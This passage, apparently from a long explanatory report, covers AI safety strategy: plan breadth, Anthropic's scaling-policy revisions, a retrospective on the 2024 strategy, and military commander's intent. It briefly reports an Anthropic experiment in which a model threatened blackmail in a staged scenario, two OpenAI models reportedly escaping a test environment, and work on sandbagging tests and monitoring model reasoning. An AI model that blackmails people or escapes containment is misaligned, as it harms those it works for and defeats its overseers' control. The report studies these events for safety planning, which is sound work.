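Taken literally, this leaves the proposal with no content, because if "everyone tries what seems best to them" counts as a plan, the field already has one. That plan also fails Riggs's own test, because although trying many approaches might produce a way to align superintelligence, somebody would still have to get every developer to use it.

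But Riggs adds a time limit. The field might search widely for two years, then concentrate on whatever had produced the best results. That version would change what people do. Somebody would have to record what each group is trying, decide what counts as a good result, and persuade the unsuccessful groups to stop. Suppose ten groups each pick the research direction they find most promising, and eight pick the same one. If the field had agreed to search widely, it would ask some of the eight to try something else. The defensible part of the proposal is that people should divide up the search deliberately and decide in advance when to review it. That would be reasonable to agree on, but it is closer to a set of complementary projects than to an end-to-end plan.

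Riggs is more persuaded by the practical objection that a central plan may be too complicated to maintain or agree on. The proposed solution is a page on the forum. When people disagree about part of the plan, those who know the subject debate it and readers vote on the arguments. If a replacement wins broad support, someone updates the page and records the reasons. This might produce a good document, but forum readers can't commit Google DeepMind or the Chinese government to anything, and their votes mostly measure their own opinions. Riggs also acknowledges that changing direction is difficult. Even if the plan takes only an afternoon to rewrite, a researcher who has to move to a different problem may need new skills and a new grant.

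Even agreeing on the problem can be hard. Chris Leong, who wrote *Path to victory*, describes a retreat on a related topic where the participants tried for a long time to define their problem and failed because they conceived of it differently. Leong suspects that exact agreement would do more harm than good, because everyone could more easily neglect the same threat. Riggs seems willing to start with less than consensus. When a reader suggested collecting every organization's explanation of how its work is supposed to help, Riggs called that a great place to start.

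Finally, a public plan could help the people it is meant to stop. If it describes in detail how inspectors will monitor AI chips, a government or company that wants to cheat can use the description to find a way around the monitoring. Riggs would announce that hardware monitoring is part of the plan, advertise for people with the right skills, and keep the details private, as security organizations routinely do. But this secrecy weakens the argument that publishing a flawed plan gets the flaws fixed, at least for the parts where a clever opponent is most likely to find one.

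### Walls, bridges and half-finished work

How much a shared plan would help depends on whether unfinished work is worth anything. Jay Bailey's *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* uses the distinction Leong borrowed to explain why people in AI safety misunderstand each other. People who think they are building a wall want more bricks, because each one helps even if the wall is unfinished. Bailey's work on standards for AI evaluations fits this view. He argues that any mature field would have such standards, as aviation does, and the work doesn't need a complete account of how it saves the world. MIRI's campaign for an international treaty is a bridge, because MIRI asks for what it believes is necessary to prevent extinction and regards anything less as insufficient.

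Bridge builders think much of the work on the wall will end up counting for nothing, while wall builders think bridge builders neglect useful, unglamorous work because they want to solve everything at once.

Riggs's test assumes that AI safety is like building a bridge. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob rejects that assumption and argues that work can be worth doing before anyone has a "complete story" of how it helps. Vaintrob thinks that planning a perfect solution from start to finish is basically impossible without superhuman assistance, and that many idealistic movements failed because they were sure they had found one. But Vaintrob also says that AI safety research can be too far removed from any realistic application.

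John Wentworth gives stricter advice in *So you want to make marginal progress*. People who work on a small piece should choose one that will be useful however someone solves the main problem, Wentworth argues, because otherwise their contribution will probably be worthless. One way to do this is to look for a smaller problem that any solution would have to solve. In Riggs's story, the carpenter could have leveled the ground, because a pavilion and a hall both need level ground. This avoids wasted work without a shared plan, but it requires some idea of what the possible buildings have in common. A reader replied that it is fine for a field to produce many worthless contributions if one of them turns out to solve the main problem, because nobody could have picked the right one in advance.

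If the work is a wall, groups can mostly choose their own work, and the field loses little if one group quits. A shared list of who is doing what might prevent some duplication. If the work is a bridge, someone needs to check that every piece has an owner and that there are enough people and money to finish it. It is usually better to finish one bridge than to half-build three, and if there aren't enough people and money to finish one, it may be better not to start.

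Leong points out that a gap can be especially dangerous when people wrongly believe someone is covering it. Even a plan that named someone for each piece wouldn't show which people were struggling and didn't want to admit it, so Leong wants groups to be open even about weaknesses they only suspect.

One area of work can be a bridge at first and a wall afterwards. A comment under Bailey's essay gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Perhaps small improvements to today's tools achieve almost nothing, but really good tools would make many further improvements possible.

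Another reader, playing devil's advocate, used the example of climate change. The Paris Agreement seems like a bridge, and losing the official who organized it would have done more damage than losing an engineer who designs instruments for measuring gas in ice cores. But without thousands of people doing jobs like the engineer's, there might have been no agreement, and it is hard to know in advance which of those jobs are unnecessary. The agreement also hasn't solved climate change, so completing a bridge may not be enough.

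### How the odds combine

A bridge with many pieces has many ways to fall down. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, shows how quickly the pieces add up, using Google DeepMind's approach, which Dickens considers the best plan from any frontier company. It needs at least eight things to be true:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out defenses.
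3. Somebody can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, or people can spot that it isn't, or it doesn't need to be.
6. Google gives enough computing power to alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment doesn't threaten humanity's survival.
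8. An AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

In a discussion of *On Google's Safety Plan*, someone who appears to have worked on the plan wrote that it should handle larger jumps in progress than those between GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but conceded that the assumption could be wrong. That makes the first condition easier to meet, though the plan still depends on it.

Dickens calls this kind of plan "depth-first", because it follows one path to its end and fails if any condition fails. A "breadth-first" plan includes several actions that depend on different conditions, so one can work even if another fails. Dickens doesn't estimate any probabilities, so the numbers below are invented, only to illustrate how they combine.

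If each of the eight conditions has a 0.9 chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A plan that needs all eight is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each condition is likely to hold. With three independent routes that each have a 0.43 chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.57³, or about 0.18, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.82.

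But the field has a limited number of people, so pursuing three routes may mean less effort on each. If that lowers each step's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, each route has only a 0.17 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is then 0.42, slightly lower than the chance for a single route with the field's full effort.

| Arrangement, with invented probabilities | Chance that at least one route works |
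|---|---|
| One route, eight steps at 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Three routes, every step at 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Three routes, every step at 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Three routes, every step at 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Three routes at 0.9 that also share an assumption held at 0.7 | 0.57 |
| One route at 0.9, with an equally good backup for every step | 0.92 |

In this example, splitting up is worthwhile as long as each step's probability stays above about 0.80. Whether it does depends on the step. Tests for dangerous abilities could improve with more staff, so dividing the staff could make the tests worse. Staffing doesn't affect whether an AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment, so dividing the staff does no harm there. Several routes therefore look better than the 0.42 suggests, provided they don't all depend on the same facts.

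One route with a backup for every step succeeds 92% of the time, compared with 68% for two complete routes made from the same sixteen pieces, because a failed step ruins a whole route unless something can replace it. Dickens wants breadth within each part of a plan, but thinks it matters most at the top level and that adding layers of branches quickly gets complicated. The arithmetic suggests that the lower levels deserve more attention than Dickens gives them, at least where a backup can take over. Often it can't, since a voluntary agreement, for example, doesn't give auditors the same powers as a law.

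Counting conditions can also mislead, because what matters is the chance that they all hold together, as Dickens says in a footnote. A treaty that depends on a single condition with a 0.2 chance is a worse bet than the chain of eight. Dickens still wants people to focus on the routes with the fewest conditions. By Dickens's reading of a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, the route with the fewest is also the strategy they think best, building the ability to halt dangerous AI development.

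The routes must also not interfere with each other. For example, the ban in *A Narrow Path* on AI that improves AI could make Google's approach less likely to succeed. One reader of Dickens's post suggested publishing many stories in which AIs behave well and including them in the training data, in the hope that models learn from the example. The reader doubted this would have much effect, but it is cheap and doesn't interfere with the other routes. One person has already received a grant to make $5,000 worth of AI-generated science fiction for this purpose.

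All of these figures assume independence, which is unrealistic. Related steps within a route tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI improves predictably, there will probably be time to work out defenses. A long chain is therefore more likely to succeed than the 0.43 calculated above. But the routes also tend to fail together, so having several of them helps less than the calculation implies.

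If every route depends on one assumption that has a 0.7 chance of being true, the field's chance of success can't exceed 0.7, however many routes it adds. A comment on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* gives a possible example. The commenter couldn't see what plan would help if a 16-hour training run could make an AI wildly superhuman without any warning signs. The commenter thinks this is unlikely, but almost every plan assumes it won't happen.

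Researchers increasingly hope to achieve safety by combining several imperfect techniques, but if all the techniques fail under the same conditions, the extra ones add no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem by comparing seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail. To find out whether the field's strategies would fail together, someone has to write down what each one assumes and compare those assumptions. Groups can do this without choosing a single plan, but they have to tell each other what they are relying on.

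## What happened to the strategy many in the field followed from 2024?

Many people in AI safety have relied on the same few assumptions at the same time without formally adopting a common plan. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong from April 2026, is a rough review of what they had been trying to do, what happened and why. The writer was one of them, and had helped with the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, the company commitments on which much of the strategy depended.

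There was no written plan to compare the results with, so the writer reconstructed the plan from memory, very quickly, for a writing residency. The writer answers no to the title's question, but less confidently than they would have in 2024.

### Buy time, use AI, solve the rest

The first step was to buy time. Companies would promise to stop if their models became too dangerous to handle, and governments would set red lines. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get far enough ahead in the AI race to spend many months of its lead on safety.

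The next step was to build AI that was powerful, but not too powerful, and use it to do useful research. People would need ways to align these systems, or at least control them. The methods could be improvised, and they only had to work on models that could make researchers two or three times as productive, not on superintelligence.

Finally, people would turn this AI labor into technical and policy solutions before the time ran out. The writer thinks this step got the least effort, because many people hoped to "wing it".

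The strategy assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for pauses once the danger was obvious. It also assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help, and that fairly weak AI could provide that help. People also had to be able to describe alignment problems precisely, because weak AI might be reliable only on tasks that are easy to specify or check.

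This led people to invest heavily in Anthropic, as a place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to gain a say in decisions. They also trained people to run evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. The commitments needed these tests to trigger them, and alarming results might persuade politicians. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of its blackmail experiment, in which a model threatened someone in a made-up scenario, was to have something to describe to policymakers. Other researchers worked on alignment and control methods for current models, or began work on approaches that AI might be able to finish later.

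By BlueDot's standard, this strategy was not an end-to-end plan, because the last step was mostly missing. But people could use it to decide where to work, and according to the writer, the community largely followed it.

### What companies promised

The idea of a responsible scaling policy comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was called ARC Evals at the time. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a company would specify which abilities its current protections could handle, how it would test for more dangerous ones, and what it would do if a model developed those before adequate protections were ready, including pausing. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because a company would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities. *RSPs are pauses done right* made a similar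 case and argued that pause campaigners had no coherent policy.

METR wrote that it expected such voluntary commitments to be insufficient, in a paragraph it revised a month after publication because readers worried that it was offering a substitute for regulation. It also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. A policy could therefore let a company continue in some circumstances, provided the company had exhausted the alternatives and told its employees, its board and the government that what it was doing was no longer safe.

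Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 (the retrospective misdates this to 2024). Perhaps its most notable part, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was the commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The commitment had an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

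Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Pause or delay, with an exception if competitors press on | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety |
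| Protection against theft of models by governments | Required at a future level | Recommended to the industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must argue that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold; the next one is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | In force since May 2025 | Stay in force |
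| Reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and public goals that aren't binding |

The retrospective is right that the policy has become substantially less strict, but mostly in what Anthropic promises about future models. Williams and Freund stress that the company didn't lower any protection it already had. Anthropic has since changed its promises again, issuing three further versions of the policy by May 26.

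The company's main argument is that the danger depends on every developer. If one pauses and the rest don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do much safety research. Another reason, according to Anthropic's announcement (2026), is that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

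This is evidence about two of the conditions Dickens listed for Google DeepMind's plan: that tests reveal dangerous abilities, and that somebody can tell which level is dangerous. Anthropic added its safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and few of them were persuaded when it said it wasn't sure it had crossed one.

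Thresholds can make a company less honest. If declaring that a model has crossed one triggers an expensive safeguard or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first, then decided that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

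Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier policy had easily given the impression of being a binding promise, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, though this is disputed. The name may have added to the confusion. An early critique, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, suggested calling such policies "Conditional Pause Commitments", which would have made it obvious what Anthropic was giving up in the rewrite.

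Other companies' commitments were mostly weaker to begin with. The retrospective ranks OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's next after Anthropic's, but finds them much less strict about when a company may keep a model in use. Many other companies don't mention withdrawing a model, and the writer thinks xAI may already have violated its own commitments.

The policies worked quite well at getting companies to write down and publish their precautions. Eleven companies besides Anthropic adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish one. Anthropic's policy also forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But the strategy needed the policies to gain time, and there is little sign that they did.

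### Faster AI and slower theory

The strategy needed more time partly because AI improved so quickly. In 2024 people knew that progress was fast but not how fast. In March 2025 METR published a graph showing steady exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and the trend held or accelerated over the following year. By April 2026 the writer thought nobody could rule out that coding would be almost fully automated by 2028. At least one skeptic has conceded the point, in a post called *@Daniel Kokotajlo easily won our bet on task lengths*.

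Ambitious research also disappointed. The retrospective's examples include mechanistic interpretability, attempts to get models to reveal what they know, and a project to build AI "scientists" that explain the world without pursuing goals of their own. Work on all of these continues, but none has been a major success.

This failure seems less serious than the writer suggests. The strategy assumed that people couldn't solve alignment by themselves, and it treated research such as interpretability partly as preparation for a time when AI could do most of the work. It is better judged by whether AI has started to do that work.

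The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Large Language Letters 04/16/2026* (zkiihne, 2026), an automated newsletter, summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic had nine Claude models work on weak-to-strong supervision, which uses a weaker model to train a stronger one as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than they are. The standard measure is how much of the performance gap between the two models the training closes. Human researchers closed 23% of it in seven days, and the Claude models closed 97% in five, but the Claude models' methods didn't generalize well. The result is impressive, but the task had a score, and the strategy's supporters expected AI to be good at tasks that are easy to check. Whether AI helps with ordinary research is harder to check. In a post on *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026), a Russian site that republishes the forum, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes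 a system it built to speed up its own work. The system didn't help the researchers much, although it did reveal some of the ways automated research goes wrong.

People were still asking for money to begin turning AI's work into solutions. Days before the retrospective, the podcast *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* carried a proposal for $100 million grants to automate AI safety.

### One company and one government

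The writer estimates that in 2024 Anthropic employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organization, but less than half of the total, and that by 2026 it had a clear majority. These are impressions, not counts, and they depend on how heavily skill is weighted. The writer doesn't think the concentration is clearly bad, because a strategy that needs Anthropic to win would naturally send people there. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if money and status distort its judgment, most of the field's best people are working at the organization making the mistake. The writer even says that the community no longer really exists independently of Anthropic.

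Several readers thought this was an exaggeration. One noted that there are many other safety organizations, and suggested that the real complaint was that too many of them were too friendly to Anthropic. Another wondered whether the writer meant that only groups close to a leading company can affect the outcome, and thought this was false for policy, governance and public opinion but plausible for technical research. A third explained that technical research is harder from outside because many worrying behaviors don't appear in small models and companies don't publish everything they find. Outsiders may spend months on a problem a company has already solved.

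A good deal of policy work happens elsewhere. *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes* lists organizations such as Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Secure AI Project as places to do it, though Greenblatt warns that some of the listed groups don't focus on catastrophic risk at all.

The strategy also had its worst luck in policy. On election night in November 2024, the writer concluded that AI governance would now be "on hard mode". The Trump administration then opposed or revoked many of the measures the writer had counted as progress, quarreled with allies whose help an international agreement would require, and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some of its officials openly oppose AI safety as a cause.

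That was already changing a little. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, by March 2026 Trump was embracing some regulation, such as on child safety and electricity prices, while still trying to override state AI laws. Kokotajlo later noted that the administration had stopped the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. But this wasn't the support the strategy depended on, and people in AI safety had little control over whether that support would come.

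### What went better than expected

Anthropic did better than many people had predicted. In 2024 it was behind OpenAI and had much less computing power than its main competitors, so plans that relied on it having one of the best models looked doubtful. By April 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were about equally good, while xAI and Meta struggled despite having more computing power.

Improvised alignment methods also kept working for longer than some people had feared. The writer had seen no AI coherently pursuing goals of its own and no deliberate sabotage of a company's work. Models were bad at acting covertly without a lot of prompting, and the reasoning OpenAI's models write before they answer was still fairly honest, which made the models easier to monitor. The writer adds that this may not last.

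Even the speed of progress had an advantage, because people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract arguments. In 2024 most demonstrations of risk were academic, but in 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do to insecure software. Events in July fit this argument. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The escape also makes the writer's remarks about well-behaved models from three months earlier look a bit dated.

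Some of the other reasons for hope are weaker. The American public distrusts AI, but mainly because of jobs and electricity, and one reader doubted that laws passed for those reasons would reduce the risk of extinction. The writer also thought European governments might now stand up to the US over AI, since they had sent troops to Greenland. Readers replied that there were only about 200 troops, and asked what a European leader could do to slow down Anthropic. One of them suggested that the Netherlands could stop supplying the machines Taiwan uses to make chips.

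Most government institutes and company safety teams survived too. Britain's AI Security Institute is even gaining influence. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that the institute will help direct a $675 million national AI fund.

### Whose plan was it?

A reader of the first post objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", not the plan of the whole field. Constellation is a research center in Berkeley where many safety researchers work. The reader added that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had put much of its work into making sure other plans could happen too.

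The objection seems right. MIRI published a separate strategy in 2024, the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. *A Narrow Path*, which called for immediate bans, came out the same year. Both started from the view that governments should stop the most dangerous AI development, a step the Berkeley strategy had dismissed as infeasible. The retrospective therefore describes only part of the field, though a large and well-connected part, and can't show what happens when everyone follows one plan.

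### Wrong assumptions, too few places, no way back

Some parts of the strategy would have failed however many people had followed it. Anthropic couldn't get clear answers from its tests, and the federal government didn't become more cautious as AI became more capable. Spreading people across more organizations wouldn't have changed either outcome, although fewer people might have been depending on clear test results and a more cautious government.

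It is harder to identify harm caused by so many people working for one company. So far the concentration is mainly a risk, the single point of failure that Riggs's critics worry about. The retrospective offers no evidence that a field with more independent experts would have put more pressure on Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, though that is possible. It also says Anthropic's success made the strategy more plausible.

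The strategy's fallback for weak commitments was to win the race and use the lead to work on safety. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains a similar provision. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. But being level with OpenAI isn't a clear lead. The fallback also depends on the same company as the original plan, so both fail if Anthropic misjudges the danger.

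METR's fallback was for a company to admit that it was going ahead unsafely and to press the government to restrain everyone. This required a government willing to listen, and the US federal government wasn't. Some states and the European Union passed their own laws, which partly substitute for federal restraint, but they mostly require companies to publish their precautions and don't require any company to pause.

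We can't tell from one participant's account which of these problems mattered most. They all happened in the same two years, and we can't test what would have happened under a different president or with half of Anthropic's safety staff working elsewhere. The writer helped design the scaling policies and naturally puts them near the center of the story, while someone who lobbies Congress might start with the election.

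A review like this also can't test the options that the plan ruled out. The strategy assumed that halting AI development was infeasible, so the people who followed it didn't seriously try. MIRI could argue that this was the biggest mistake, and nothing in the retrospective would refute it. No document from 2024 records how confident people were in each assumption, or what they meant to do if Anthropic weakened its policy, so the writer has to rely on memory after finding out how things went.

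## How does commander's intent work, and is it understood?

When Anthropic weakened its scaling policy, the people who had relied on it had no agreed guidance on what to do next. Armies expect their orders to go out of date, so they include a short paragraph, the commander's intent, to help officers act sensibly when the rest of the order no longer fits the situation. The idea is about two centuries old, but very few researchers have tested whether officers understand the paragraph as its writer meant it.

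### A Prussian idea in an American manual

Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The reformers who rebuilt it, such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, came to see that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought commanders could plan how to mobilize and assemble an army but could not rely on any plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted them to issue only the most essential orders. He argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over others' work and ends up with more than anyone could do. The Germans called this approach *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", and wrote it into their regulations in 1888, after decades of debate and three wars.

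The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) describes this history and the American version of the approach. American officers used parts of the approach long before it was official. In its 1905 regulations, the Army already told commanders to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before an order arrived. But the Army added commander's intent to its main operations manual only in 1982, after a decade of increasingly centralized decisions and a failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran.

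The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 still seems to be the current one. *Doctrine Debrief*, Thompson's podcast episode about the Army manuals updated in 2025, covers the main operations manuals and several others but doesn't list ADP 6-0. The Army's reasons for delegating also still apply. In the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), published in October, its vice chief of staff warns that constant surveillance and deadlier weapons leave less time to make decisions.

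The 2019 edition also clarified the term "mission command". Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the Army had been using it for a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported it. The new manual keeps the name for the philosophy and brings back the older term "command and control" for the exercise of authority in general. Mission command is one way of exercising that authority, so it still requires someone to be in charge.

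### Who decides what

Under *Auftragstaktik*, the superior gives the subordinate a clearly defined goal, a time frame and the necessary resources. The subordinate decides how to reach the goal.

The U.S. Army offers a letter from the American Civil War as a model. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and get as far into the enemy's interior as he could, damaging its resources for war. Grant explained that he wanted all parts of the Union army to work together. He left Sherman free to do his share in his own way, but asked him for a plan as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later with his plan and his understanding of its purpose, which included keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks.

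A modern order is more detailed, with five standard paragraphs on the situation, the mission, its execution, supplies, and command and communications. It tells each unit what to do, when, where and, above all, why, and includes the minimum instructions units need to coordinate. It isn't supposed to tell them how to do their tasks.

The intent is a brief part of this order that states the operation's broader purpose and the conditions that should exist when it ends. It may also list a few key tasks the whole force must accomplish. Commanders should write it themselves and deliver it in person if they can, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of orders had gone out in his name, but he drafted only the intention himself.

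Commander's intent therefore accompanies a plan and doesn't replace it. The manual expects subordinates to follow the plan until they realize it no longer suits the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unforeseen or a much better opportunity has appeared. They then have a duty to act, not just permission. They should consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of losing coordination with the rest of the operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. They contact the commander first if there is time, and otherwise act within the intent and report when they can.

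The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* quotes similar Marine Corps doctrine, in which intent allows subordinates to depart from the original plan while still serving their superiors' aims. It also reports that commanders have trouble writing statements of intent.

Senior commanders keep planning after they delegate the details. The U.S. Army wants them to spend their time on "branches", such as the fallback to a voluntary agreement in the invented sandbagging plan, and "sequels", the operations that come next. Commanders also remain responsible for how subordinates use the authority delegated to them, so they have to check on their subordinates and sometimes correct them.

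### When the Army wants tighter control

The Army bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Mission orders specify results and leave out methods, and disciplined initiative is the duty to depart from those orders when they no longer work. Risk acceptance includes superiors backing subordinates who make good-faith mistakes in training, because otherwise few would dare to depart from an order in combat.

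Most of the effort goes into the first three principles. Competence comes from years of training. Trust has few shortcuts, according to the manual, and has to extend to the commanders of neighboring units as well as up and down the hierarchy. Shared understanding means people have a common view of the situation and the problem. They needn't agree on a solution, but they have to keep talking because the understanding doesn't last. When the Army has to put strangers together in a hurry, it relies on their shared doctrine and vocabulary.

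Other Western armies have similar principles. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) compares them and quotes Australian doctrine from 2024, under which mission command isn't possible without commander's intent. The Australian definition of intent includes the purpose, method and end state. The American definition leaves out the method, though the optional key tasks can specify some of it.

Subordinates are supposed to get more freedom in some operations than in others. The U.S. Army calls for tighter control when several units must act in close synchrony or effects must come together within a short time. Its examples include crossing a river, breaching an obstacle and landing troops by air. In Jay Bailey's terms, these are "bridges", because one late unit can ruin the work of all the others. Pursuing a retreating enemy needs much less coordination, and too much can waste opportunities. The right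 amount of control can also change within one operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing require more precise timing than the ground fighting that follows.

Even the Army doesn't recommend full mission command for everyone. It says commanders should consider how risky and how legally and ethically ambiguous an operation is, and how well trained their subordinates are. They should delegate less to people who don't trust each other or understand the situation in the same way.

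The Army doesn't always practice what it recommends, either. The manual calls for officers to get used to mission command in their daily work at base, because they can't suddenly learn it in a war. But War Room, an online journal of the Army War College, quotes General Stephen Townsend and two fellow officers, who wrote in April 2019 that bureaucracy at Army bases was often at odds with the doctrine.

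### Seven things an intent can include

Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions, identified seven things someone would want to know if they could question the person giving an order. *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)* (Batista, 2008) lists them. The table's examples come from the hypothetical effort to get every frontier developer to use a sandbagging test.

| Klein's component | Example |
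|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | No developer releases a model with dangerous abilities that went unnoticed because the model hid them |
| Objective, or a picture of the desired outcome | Every frontier developer runs a proven test before each release, and outsiders can see the result |
| Sequence of steps | Publish the test, repeat it elsewhere, make it compulsory, run it, audit the results |
| Rationale for the plan | No legislature will require a test that only its inventors have tried |
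| Key decisions | Whether to accept a voluntary agreement if the law fails |
| Anti-goals, or outcomes to avoid | Developers adopt the test and drop their other checks |
| Constraints and other considerations | Nobody publishes details that would help a developer train a model to pass |

Anti-goals are easy to confuse with constraints. A constraint restricts what people may do, while an anti-goal is a bad result they should avoid, however it comes about. The groups in the example could respect the constraint and still persuade developers that one test was enough.

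An intent statement doesn't need all seven components, and a short one can't fit them all, but American commanders often left out the higher-level purpose, which their own doctrine required. In the early 1990s, Klein and his colleagues analyzed 35 intent statements that officers had written during brigade and battalion exercises at the Army's National Training Center in California. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, reports that only eight gave the higher-level purpose, even though commanders were supposed to understand the plan two levels up. Nearly all described the desired outcome. More than a third of the content described the plan itself, which was already elsewhere in the order.

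Klein suggested that the exercise might be to blame, because it didn't include the activity of any higher formation, such as a division or corps. The officers may not have had much of a higher purpose to write about.

Stewart, a Canadian defense scientist, compares these statements with two surveys of what officers think an intent should include. The purpose ranked third out of eight components in a survey of 76 Australian officers, and fourth in a survey of 103 British personnel, nearly all from the army. The Australians and British seem to value the purpose more than the Americans did, but the surveys measured opinions, while Klein examined what officers had written. British officers might also leave out the purpose when they are tired and have an order to finish.

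Anti-goals came last in the Australian survey and were the rarest component in the American statements. The British officers didn't suggest anything equivalent. Soldiers may have less need for anti-goals because the law of war and rules of engagement already limit what they do. A group without such rules would have to put more of its limits into the intent.

Lawrence Shattuck, an American lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, describes how an experienced officer can get an intent wrong. A brigade commander who was proud of his clear intent statements wrote a long one that mostly told each unit where to go and what to attack. A unit that couldn't do its task could learn little from the statement about what would be useful instead. When one of his battalion commanders asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he answered that it had to get one thing right, or another unit wouldn't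 be able to get through. Shattuck thinks this answer was arguably a better intent than the written statement.

### What commanders leave unsaid

Even a good statement of intent leaves out most of what a commander wants. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who also worked in Canadian defense research, distinguish explicit intent, which the commander states, from implicit intent, which the commander assumes people already understand. They compare intent to an iceberg. Explicit intent is the small tip, and below it are all the personal, military and cultural expectations people use to interpret it.

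Suppose a commander tells a company to hold a bridge until dark. The commander probably also wants the bridge intact, the nearby village unharmed and a warning if the company is about to lose. A subordinate who has worked with the commander for years may know all this, but a newcomer from another army may blow up the bridge to stop the enemy from taking it.

Pigeau and McCann use "common intent" to mean the explicit and relevant implicit intent that people actually share. Armies try to check for it in advance. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and explain how they plan to carry out their tasks. The commander can then correct any misunderstanding before the operation starts. Sherman did much the same by letter when he replied to Grant.

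Without such a check, commanders can easily assume their intent is clear. *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) describes command experiments in which commanders often thought their subordinates understood their intent because everyone could see the same picture of the battle on a screen. But the picture didn't show what the commander wanted to do, and the subordinates couldn't work it out.

People can also disagree about what kind of guidance an intent is. Some treat it as a boundary within which subordinates may choose any solution. Others treat it as pointing to one solution, so subordinates should work out what the commander would do and do it. Stewart takes this distinction from David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who call the two approaches "problem bounding" and "problem solving". They associate the first with the British army and the second with the American army since the Second World War, and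 estimate that American-style directives often contain three times as much detail.

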